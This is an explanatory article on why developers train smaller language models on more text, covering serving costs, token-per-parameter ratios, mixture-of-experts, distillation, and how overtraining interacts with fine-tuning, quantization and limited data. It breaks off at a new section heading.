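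In a practical test, researchers trained three versions of a model with about 1 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens. The version with 24 layers and a width of 2,048 took 3.61 seconds to read 128 tokens and write 256. The one with 16 layers took 2.57 seconds, and the one with 12 layers and a width of 3,072 took 1.96 seconds. All three had the same average accuracy, 0.52, on a range of standard tests. The widest version, Morph-1B, was 1.8 times as fast as the deepest and needed no extra training compute. Shrinking the model to make it faster would have required more training text to keep the loss the same.

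The measurements used one request at a time on a single GPU, where the number of layers matters most. The group lacked the resources to train models with 7 billion parameters. They found that models with nearly the same loss can differ on individual tests, so they use the law only to choose a few candidates. They then train those and pick the best by measured speed and accuracy. The differences on individual tests qualify the closer agreement between loss and average accuracy that Sardana and colleagues found in their experiments.

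A model's speed depends on more than its ratio of width to depth. Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, point out that Qwen2.5-1.5B generates more tokens per second than Qwen3-0.6B, although it is larger and has the same number of layers. They kept the number of layers fixed, partly because removing layers tends to hurt performance after fine-tuning, and varied the width and the division of parameters between attention and the rest of each layer. They also varied how many attention heads share the same stored data, since sharing reduces the memory traffic for each token. Across more than 200 models, loss followed a U-shaped curve in both width and the division of parameters, so changing either too much to gain speed made the model worse. Their best design at 3 billion parameters generated up to 42% more tokens per second than the Llama 3.2 design of the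 same size and was more accurate after identical training.

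## How serving costs led developers to smaller models trained for longer

A developer pays for training once, before the first user arrives, and then pays for serving with every token. Averaged over all the tokens the model ever serves, one token costs

F/T + v,

where F is the cost of training, T the number of tokens served and v the cost of serving one of them. As T grows, the share of F that falls on each token shrinks towards nothing, while v stays the same. A developer who expects little demand should therefore keep F low and train a compute-optimal model. One who expects heavy demand should accept a higher F in exchange for a lower v, which means a smaller model trained on more text.

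Sardana and colleagues calculate the financial cost for a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects 1.5 billion requests. Training a 16-billion-parameter model on 3.35 trillion tokens instead lowers the lifetime cost by 17%. The smaller model takes about 15% more compute to train but 47% less for each token it serves. A 17% saving therefore implies that serving the larger model would have cost about as much as training it. On these figures, the two models break even at roughly 440 million requests, and with only 100 million, the smaller one would cost about a tenth more.

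Epoch AI describes AI models as "train once, deploy many". Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, but running a copy takes only a few dozen. Epoch estimates that the techniques for trading training compute against inference compute, taken together, give a roughly one-to-one trade, so ten times the training compute cuts inference compute about tenfold at the same performance. The estimate is rough, and the trade works only over a few orders of magnitude. Under the Chinchilla loss law, overtraining alone starts out much better than one to one, since halving the size of a compute-optimal model takes only 21 to 26% more training compute for the same performance. Averaged over the full reduction to a quarter of the compute-optimal size, the trade is about one to one.

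Hoffmann and colleagues noted in 2022 that Chinchilla, at a quarter of Gopher's size, also needed less memory and compute to run, but they treated this as a side benefit. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues made it the aim in *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first Llama models. They wrote that, for a given level of performance, the preferred model is "not the fastest to train but the fastest ...". They noted that the Chinchilla rule recommends 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters, whereas their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

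### Memory, batches and response time

FLOP counts understate the advantage of a small model in some settings and overstate it in others, because arithmetic seldom takes up most of the time when a model writes an answer. For every new token, the chip must move all the weights (the parameters) from its memory to its processing units. Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An Nvidia A100, the GPU in Sardana and colleagues' cost calculation, reads about 2 trillion bytes a second and performs at most 312 trillion operations a second. Reading the weights once therefore takes 8 milliseconds, while the 16 billion operations for one token take 0.05 milliseconds. With a single user, the processing units work for less than 1% of the time, which is the low utilisation that Sardana and colleagues assume for writing answers. The user gets at most 125 tokens a second, and halving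 the number of weights would double that speed.

Batching requests from many users spreads the time spent reading the model's weights over all of them. On an A100, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic until the batch reaches about 150 requests, so adding a request to a smaller batch takes little extra time.

Memory usually runs out sooner. For each conversation, the chip must store numbers that attention uses for every earlier token. For Llama 3 8B, these take up 131 kilobytes per token, or about 1.1 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. An 80-gigabyte A100 can hold the weights and about 60 conversations of that length. At every step, the chip must read this stored data as well as the weights. When memory is full, a step takes 40 milliseconds, so each user gets 25 tokens a second and the chip produces about 1,500. Compared with serving one user at a time, each user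 gets tokens at a fifth of the speed, but each token costs a twelfth as much.

Llama 3 70B needs 140 gigabytes for its weights, more than one A100 holds. Two A100s leave 20 gigabytes free, enough for seven conversations at 2.7 gigabytes each. Every user again gets about 25 tokens a second, but each chip now produces fewer than 90. A token from the larger model costs about 17 times as much as one from the smaller model, although it takes only 8.75 times the FLOP. On eight chips, the weights fill less than a quarter of the memory, which leaves room for about 186 conversations. The cost ratio drops to 2.6, because each conversation needs only two and a half times as much memory in the larger model. With shorter conversations, the ratio rises again towards that of the FLOP counts. All these figures are upper limits set by the size and speed of the memory, and real servers fall short of them.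 Still, a small model most benefits someone with little hardware and few users, since a provider with enough traffic to fill large groups of chips loses less by serving a big model.

Developers also changed the architecture to make serving cheaper. In the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, every attention head kept its own set of stored numbers, so the model stored four times as much per token as Llama 3 8B. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) let groups of heads share one set of stored numbers in the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models, citing better scaling at inference.

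A slightly larger model takes slightly more FLOP to run, but if it no longer fits on one device, its owner has to buy another or do without the model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, needs 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. LLaMA's developers stressed that their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and ran on a single V100, an older Nvidia GPU. *Benchmarking quantized LLaMa-based models on the Brazilian Secondary School Exam* (2023) lists a requirement of at least 28 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter version, or four bytes per parameter. Its experiments used llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary processors, with models compressed to about four bits per parameter. At four bits, 7 billion parameters take about 3.5 gigabytes, which a home computer can hold.

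Competition adds to the pressure to cut serving costs. Once a developer has published a model's weights, any hosting company can serve it without having to earn back the cost of training. The price of a token then tends towards v, the cost of serving it, and a company selling access to a closed model of similar quality has to compete with that price. In a 2024 letter that AI for Less Suffering quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claimed that developers could run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on their own infrastructure at roughly half the cost of using GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

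### When other people pay for serving

When a model's weights are open, different parties pay for the two parts of its lifetime compute, 6ND + 2NT. Meta pays for training its models (6ND), and whoever runs a copy pays for inference (2NT). Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 75 times the compute-optimal amount of text, even though, if it served nobody itself and considered only its own costs, it would have no reason to spend more on training to make each token cheaper.

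The extra cost was small by Meta's standards. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 2% of the compute used for the 405-billion-parameter flagship, and Meta had already collected the text. The longer training also made the model more attractive to users. Most users of open models look for the best model that runs on the hardware they have, so a developer competing for them has to offer the best model of a given size, however much training compute that takes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the smaller models as better than compute-optimal ones at the same inference budget and better than rivals with similar numbers of parameters. In their account for practitioners, Sardana and colleagues also attribute the rise in training length partly to the popularity of capable models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, which are cheaper to adapt and deploy.

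Companies have different reasons for paying to get their models adopted. According to Fortune (2024), the Meta executives who favored an open release of Llama 2 expected it to improve the model faster and at lower cost, and to help Meta catch up with its rivals. Others at the company asked how Meta could ever charge for a product that customers were used to getting free, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used it for hacking. The Decoder's *How Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg plans to make money from open-source AI* compares the strategy with Google's for Android, in that Meta shares the common infrastructure but not the versions built into its own products. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Fortune (2026) reports that when Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026, he argued that American open models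 should be the best in the world. These reasons for giving a model away are also reasons for overtraining it only because a free model that is expensive to run attracts fewer users. Meta also runs its models in its own products, so it performs part of the 2NT inference compute itself.

Touvron and colleagues report that pretraining the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million GPU-hours and emitted an estimated 539 tonnes of CO₂, and they note that open release spares other companies from repeating the work. If the released model is also overtrained, every company that hosts it pays less for each token. From society's point of view, the T that would justify the extra training is therefore the total number of tokens served by all hosts.

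Much smaller groups also trained small models for longer. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) describes a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 627 billion tokens, compared with a compute-optimal 54 billion. *TinyLlama* (2024) introduced an open model with 1.1 billion parameters and cited LLaMA's inference argument and easier access for researchers as motives. Version 1.1 processed 2 trillion tokens, or about 1,800 per parameter. Competition may also have made long training a habit. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a newsletter article on the 2024 release, concluded that a developer should now train on all the data it has or fall behind.

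### Tokens per parameter since GPT-3

The parameter and training token counts in the next table come from the developers' own reports. The GPT-3 figures are from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and those for Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, are from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). The last column shows each model's ratio of training tokens to parameters divided by 20, the rule-of-thumb optimum.

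| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 7 |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 286 | 14 |
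| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 29 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 4,400 | 220 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 3,000 |

Between February 2023 and April 2024, the ratio of training tokens to parameters for Meta's smallest model rose more than twelvefold. The largest models stayed close to the compute-optimal ratio. Qwen3-0.6B's ratio is six times the highest among the models that Sardana and colleagues trained.

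Tokens per parameter are easily confused with multiples of the recommended ratio. Llama 2 7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, or 14 times the recommended ratio, but Roberts and colleagues write in an appendix that it processed about 290 times the ratio. They make the same mistake with two Google models, Gemma 7B (857 tokens per parameter, or 43 times the ratio) and Gemma 2 9B (889, or 44 times). The figure of 75 for Llama 3 8B, which Willison repeats in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*, is in fact a multiple. It differs from the 94 in the table because it uses Meta's own estimate of 200 billion compute-optimal tokens, or 25 per parameter.

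Serving costs only partly explain the move to smaller models. LLaMA-13B took about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP to train, a quarter of GPT-3's 3.2 × 10²³, yet it did better on most benchmarks and needed a thirteenth of the compute per token. GPT-3 was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on, so the early move to smaller models partly corrected a mistake. Under the loss law, shrinking a model without raising its loss requires extra training compute only below the compute-optimal size.

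Small models also have high ratios of training tokens to parameters because developers train every size in a family on the same corpus, as Meta did for Llama 2 and Alibaba for Qwen3. The ratio then rises as model size falls, whatever demand the developer expects. For the first LLaMA, however, Meta trained the two smaller models on 1.0 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Touvron and colleagues justified training Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens as a good balance of performance and cost, and even then the training loss showed no sign of levelling off.

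The amount of text a token represents also varies between tokenizers. Willison notes that Llama 3's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, up from 32,000 in Llama 2, and uses about 15% fewer tokens for the same passage. Fifteen trillion Llama 3 tokens therefore represent as much text as roughly 17.6 trillion Llama 2 tokens.

Training on more text came with better results, but the text itself was also changing. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* lists scores from the company's leaderboard of open models. Llama 3 8B scored 13.4, ahead of Llama 2 13B at 11.0 and Falcon-40B at 11.3, a model five times its size trained on 25 tokens per parameter. Qwen 2 7B, from the generation before Qwen3, scored 23.7, but its developers had not said how many tokens they used, so its lead over Llama 3 8B can't be attributed to a known difference in the amount of text. Sardana and colleagues also ask how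 much of the improvement between Llama generations came from longer training and how much from better data or design.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has both an active and a total parameter count, so it has two ratios of training tokens to parameters. The ratio using active parameters relates the length of training to the compute needed for each token at inference, while the ratio using total parameters relates it to the memory the model occupies.

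| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Per total parameter | Per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 2024 | 132 billion | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 91 | 333 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 153 | 1,640 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 |

Sardana and colleagues say that their scaling law inspired DBRX, which Databricks built after their work. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 and published its total parameters, active parameters and training tokens. Dividing the tokens by either parameter count gives a ratio that has no natural comparison with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues found for dense models. GLM-5 resembles Llama 3 405B if the ratio uses total parameters, but looks heavily overtrained if it uses active parameters.

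A mixture-of-experts model needs fewer FLOP per token than a dense model of the same quality, in both training and use. Overtraining reduces the compute needed in use but increases the compute needed for training. Mixture-of-experts models need more memory, however. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5's weights fill more than nine 80-gigabyte GPUs, although each token takes about as much arithmetic as in a dense model with 40 billion parameters.

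Mixture-of-experts models also need batches many times larger than dense models do to keep the chips busy. Each expert layer in Qwen3-235B-A22B sends every token to 8 of 128 alternative blocks, called experts. With one user, the chips read only those 8. If experts were picked at random, a batch of 16 would already need 64% of them and a batch of 64 would need 98%. The chips would then read nearly the whole model at every step, as they would for a dense model of the same total size, but each expert would do arithmetic for only a few tokens. A company with millions of users can gather large enough batches, but someone with a single GPU usually cannot and may not have room for the weights, so small dense models still have a market that mixture-of-experts models serve less well.

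### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary pretraining, the student learns at each position which token actually came next. A teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible next token, so the student also learns which other continuations were plausible. Meta, for example, used the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B when pretraining Llama 3.2 1B, to keep much of their performance in a model with lower hardware requirements, according to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a study that adapted the 1B model to predict defects in 3D printing.

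A student model takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size, but it takes more to train because the teacher has to process the text too. A student with 1 billion parameters takes about 6 billion FLOP per training token. Running teachers with 8 and 70 billion parameters over the same token takes another 156 billion, 26 times as much. If both teachers had processed all of the student's text, the same total compute could have trained the student alone on 27 times as many tokens. Epoch AI therefore groups distillation with overtraining, among the methods that raise training compute and lower inference compute at constant performance.

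*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Dan Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, examined whether a teacher is worth the compute it requires. They fitted a law that predicts a student's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and the quality of its teacher, and compared distillation with ordinary training at equal compute. If a teacher already exists, or the developer plans to distil many students from it, distillation works better up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the student's size. Above that amount, ordinary training does as well or better. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is generally better. They also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student when the gap between the two is too wide.

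The teacher is a second fixed cost and, like the first, is easier to justify the more the developer uses it. A company that sells a large model has already paid for a teacher. It can also store the teacher's outputs and train several students on them. This favours companies that release families of models, and gives them a reason to train a large one even if most of their customers will use the small ones. The Llama Team used the 405-billion-parameter flagship to improve the smaller Llama 3 models after pretraining. The Qwen Team did the same with its larger models, and reports that distilling the small ones took about a tenth of the GPU-hours needed to put them through the full sequence of later training stages.

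### Closed models and token prices

Companies that sell access to closed models pay for both training and serving, so their incentive to make models smaller should be clearer. This is harder to check because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes or training token counts of their leading models. They do publish prices, and anyone can measure how fast the models respond.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. By the end of 2024 it was charging $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, which was also much faster. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI used such prices and speeds in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (December 2024) to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. He warned that either estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. GPT-4 is usually said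 to have 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure from leaks that OpenAI has not confirmed. If all three numbers are roughly right, leading models shrank to between a ninth and a quarter of GPT-4's size in under two years. Erdil wrote that the likely causes included unexpectedly high demand, the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling rule to Chinchilla's, and distillation.

The direction of this estimate is more believable than its size. A provider can also speed up a model by spreading it over more chips or storing it with fewer bits per parameter, and can lower the price by filling larger batches, buying newer hardware or accepting a thinner margin. As the A100 example showed, cost per token can differ between two models by much more or much less than their parameter counts. For a mixture-of-experts model, the speed users see is also not enough to distinguish total from active parameters.

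GPT-4.5 was a commercial test of the argument. OpenAI released it in February 2025, called it its largest model for chat, and charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, thirty and fifteen times the prices of GPT-4o. In April it announced that developers would lose access on 14 July, less than five months after the release. It recommended GPT-4.1 instead, which was priced at $2 and $8 and which it described as similar or better in many respects, at much lower cost and latency. A high v evidently contributed to that decision. But OpenAI's newer reasoning models, which use extra inference compute on each question, were also better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and programming, so OpenAI might have withdrawn it soon even at a lower price.

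Developers still sold large models, however. In April 2026 Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview, which it opened only to selected organisations, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, its general flagship at the time, and twenty-five times the price of its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of any of the three, and prices depend on scarcity and what customers will pay as well as the cost of serving.

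Such tiers fit the fixed-cost argument better than a steady decline in size would. The best size for a model depends on how many tokens it will serve, and a company with several models can direct different demand to each. A small model with a low v handles the very large number of routine requests. Difficult work for which customers will pay a high price can justify a larger model, which can also be used as a teacher for the others.

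## Where longer training stops paying

A small model repays its extra training only as long as more text keeps making it better. In controlled tests it does, and by a predictable amount. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They rewrote the Chinchilla loss law in terms of training compute C and the ratio M = D/N, assuming that the exponents α and β are equal:

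L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) C^(−η), with η = α/2.

At a fixed compute budget C, the avoidable part of the loss, L − E, is smallest at the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters and grows slowly on either side of it. Overtraining to a given ratio raises the avoidable loss by the same percentage at every scale. If both exponents are 0.35 and the optimal ratio is 20, a model trained at 640 tokens per parameter has about 19% more avoidable loss than a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute.

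Gadre and colleagues fitted this law to five small runs, only one of them at a high ratio of tokens to parameters. The law then predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, though that run took 300 times as much compute as the five together. An error of 0.7% is about 0.016 in loss, much less than the reduction of about 0.23 that the corrected Chinchilla fit gives for training a model of that size on 640 tokens per parameter instead of 20. A developer can use a forecast that accurate to decide in advance whether the longer run is worth its cost.

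Test scores are harder to forecast. For the same model, the predicted average error on 17 tests was off by 3.6%, even though this fit used more compute. Predictions for single tests were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the prediction for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was off by 26 to 82%, depending on the training text.

The highest ratio of tokens to parameters in these runs is about a third of Llama 3 8B's, though Sardana and colleagues found that a very small model's loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. Both groups measured models straight after pretraining. Developers usually alter a model before anyone uses it, which can erase some of the gain from longer training.

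### Fine-tuning

Developers usually alter a pretrained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of long pretraining survives fine-tuning. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They fine-tuned these copies on a set of assistant conversations and chose a separate learning rate for each copy. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights.

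The copy of the model trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but worse afterwards, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, which scores answers to instructions, and by about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions. It did only as well as the copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no lasting benefit. When Springer and colleagues taught the model to handle images instead, its image scores kept rising with longer pretraining, but some of its text scores fell. They found no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

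Their explanation is that the longer a model trains, the more a given change to its weights harms it. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed strength to the weights. Longer training improved the models without noise but also increased the damage from adding it. Past a certain number of tokens, the damage grew faster than the improvement, so the loss of the models with noise began to rise. With stronger noise, the rise began after fewer tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. When they chose the best learning rate for each of six fine-tuning tasks, longer pretraining eventually raised the loss on ordinary web text for four tasks and the loss on the task itself for two.

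A simplified network shows why this can happen. It has two layers, each a d × d matrix, and it learns the features of its data one after another, the strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². Each feature also gives noise another way to do harm, and with noise of variance γ² in every weight the added harm is at least 2dγ²σ. The loss of the disturbed network therefore changes by at least

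(2dγ² − σ)σ.

This is positive once σ falls below 2dγ². After that, each additional feature makes the disturbed network worse, although it still improves the undisturbed one.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem more to the learning-rate schedule than to the number of tokens. Most developers lower the learning rate during pretraining, often to almost zero, because this gives a lower final loss. It also lets the model settle in a sharper minimum, where the loss rises steeply if the weights move. In one dimension, with a loss of ½sx² and a learning rate η, each training step turns x into (1 − ηs)x. If the curvature s is above 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so the model can't stay there. A smaller η raises that threshold, so the model can stay in sharper minima. When fine-tuning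 later moves the weights, the same movement raises the pretraining loss more than it would in a flatter minimum.

Two open models let us separate the effect of training length from that of the learning rate. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion, kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In both models, sharpness stayed flat through trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply when the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

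This explanation fits the OLMo-1B result, because the later copies also came from a stage with a lower learning rate. It fits the small controlled runs less well, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of them and the longer runs were still more fragile. But under their schedule a longer run also takes more steps at low learning rates, so the two causes increase together. Rofin and colleagues call their own evidence correlational, and most of it comes from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

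If the learning-rate schedule is to blame, developers can change it. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and never lowered the learning rate after the initial warm-up. These models finished pretraining with a loss 0.07 and 0.13 higher than the best of those with a falling rate, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher on average. The 0.3-point lead is slight, but Yano and colleagues report the same advantage in runs of 2 trillion tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, an 8-billion-parameter model's loss falls by about 0.13 when its training text grows from 160 billion tokens to 15 trillion. Evidently, a model can have a pretraining loss that much lower than another's and still fall behind it after fine-tuning. This weakens the assumption, behind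 every calculation of the best model size, that equal loss means equal quality.

There are milder remedies too. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a lower learning rate preserves more of the original abilities at the same training loss, but they did not check how well the resulting models follow new instructions. They also cite *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, in which Watts and colleagues (2026) reduced forgetting by limiting sharpness during pretraining.

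### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantization means rounding a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits. Like a smaller model, a quantized one takes up less memory, and the chip reads fewer bytes for each token. At 4 bits per weight, Llama 3 8B takes up 4 gigabytes instead of 16. A developer who overtrains a model to make it cheap to serve will usually want to quantize it as well. If overtraining makes quantization more harmful, the developer can't get the full benefit of both.

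Rounding disturbs the weights much as noise does, and Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that the damage grows with training. They ran 465 pretraining runs, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters and up to 26 billion tokens, and rounded the finished models to various precisions. The increase in loss followed

δ = C_T × (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) × e^(−P/γ),

where P is the number of bits per weight and the other constants are fitted. The exponents on D and N came out similar, so the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. It rises exponentially as bits are removed. For the most overtrained of the small models, at close to 900 tokens per parameter, it could outweigh the benefit of further text, so that longer training made the rounded model worse.

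In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) measured over 1,500 rounded copies of the open Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters), taken at up to 206 billion training tokens. In their fit, the loss added by rounding is proportional to D^0.53 / (N^0.23 × P^5.5), where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits. Doubling the training text raises the added loss by 44%, and going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it almost fivefold. They used such fits to estimate how much text a model can train on before rounding adds 0.2 to its loss, which cuts the probability it gives to the correct token by about 18%.

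| Parameters | Training tokens at 4 bits | Tokens per parameter | Training tokens at 3 bits | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,440 | 0.11 trillion | 109 |
| 7 billion | 4.5 trillion | 640 | 0.30 trillion | 43 |
| 70 billion | 17 trillion | 250 | 1.0 trillion | 15 |
| 405 billion | 48 trillion | 120 | 2.6 trillion | 6 |

A larger model tolerates more text in total but fewer tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues' formula instead puts the limit at about the same number of tokens per parameter for every model size. The two results agree on the direction of the effect but differ on what it means for large models.

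For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula fitted to Pythia predicts that rounding the weights to 4 bits adds about 0.4 to the loss. That is three times the reduction in loss from training beyond the compute-optimal amount. By this estimate, the model would perform better at 4 bits with far less training. But 15 trillion tokens is about 70 times the length of the longest run used to fit the formula, and the Pythia models were trained differently from current ones.

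In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) checked models from that range. They rounded hundreds of saved copies from six open model projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from rounding increased early in training, stayed roughly constant for some 10 trillion tokens and then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. To test the cause, they trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate at six points. Rounding damaged the finished versions about equally, although the longest training run used about eight times as much text as the shortest.

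They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with two learning-rate schedules. When the rate fell gradually throughout the run, more training text meant more damage from rounding, as Kumar and colleagues had reported. When the rate stayed constant until a short decline at the end, the damage stopped growing in the 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly in the 70-million-parameter model. The amount of text therefore has some effect of its own, at least in the smallest model, but the published laws attribute too much to it. Developers can also reduce the damage by averaging the weights of several versions of a model. OLMo 2's developers released such an average for three of the model's four sizes, and each average withstood rounding better than any of the versions used to make it.

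Training in low precision from the start avoids part of the problem. If a model works with rounded weights throughout, it learns weights that tolerate rounding, and Kumar and colleagues found that such models lose less when rounded further. But they also behave as if they had fewer parameters:

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ)).

Low precision acts like a smaller effective parameter count, which increases the size penalty A/N^α, and training on more text cannot remove that penalty. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) describes the effect in a similar way. When weights and intermediate results both use P bits, the compute required is roughly proportional to P, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that 7 to 8 bits make the best use of training compute. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to keep the same loss. For a model of fixed size, the best training precision rises with the number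 of tokens, so a heavily overtrained model needs more bits than a compute-optimal one.

Ouyang and colleagues tested BitNet, an extreme form of low-precision training in which each weight can take only three values. They trained BitNet models with 120 million and 1.2 billion parameters alongside ordinary 16-bit models of the same sizes. Each pair had almost the same loss at first, but the smaller BitNet model then fell behind, and the larger one did too later in training. This suggests that low-precision training delays the gap but does not eliminate it.

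### The supply of text

A model with 1.4 billion parameters needs 2.6 trillion training tokens to match Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters. Gadre and colleagues said they stopped at 640 tokens per parameter partly because the public datasets available to them had fewer than 2.6 trillion tokens. They also noted that nobody outside Meta knows whether Llama 3 8B was trained on each text only once.

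A developer without enough new text can repeat what it has. In the scaling law of Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), each repetition helps less than the one before but never does harm. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that repetition eventually does harm. They trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. The loss of a 300-million-parameter model on new text first fell and then rose as the model overfitted. Larger models did not solve the problem, since one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen such cases, but left most of them out when fitting their law.

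Better settings helped a great deal. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. The usual strength is 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that 3.2 worked best for the largest models, with eight passes over the data. When they tuned this and other settings for each size, larger models always did better, and the fitted curve approached a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, did better still. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to get below 3.43. Kim and colleagues estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss of an ensemble with more and larger models.

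When text is scarce but compute is plentiful, the best strategy is thus nearly the reverse of overtraining. The developer trains more parameters than the text would normally justify, then reduces the compute needed to serve the result. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into one 300-million-parameter model, which kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and beat the 3.43 limit. But training eight models for 16 passes each takes 128 times the compute of training one model for one pass, not counting distillation.

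They also tried the method on an existing model that they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat the standard method using all 73 billion. This setting is more realistic, but it still uses far fewer tokens than the trillions in a full pretraining run.

Developers can also have models write new training text. Alibaba's Qwen Team reports that its earlier models generated trillions of the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code. Ouyang and colleagues expect synthetic text to make runs of 100 trillion tokens possible despite the limited supply of text on the web. It is less clear whether a generated token is as useful as a fresh one. In the best evidence from Kim and colleagues, a 300-million-parameter model improved when they trained it on the outputs of another model of the same size,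 which had learned from the same 200 million tokens. A model's outputs can therefore help even when they add no new information about the world, but that experiment is much too small to show how well the method works at larger scales.

### Room for facts

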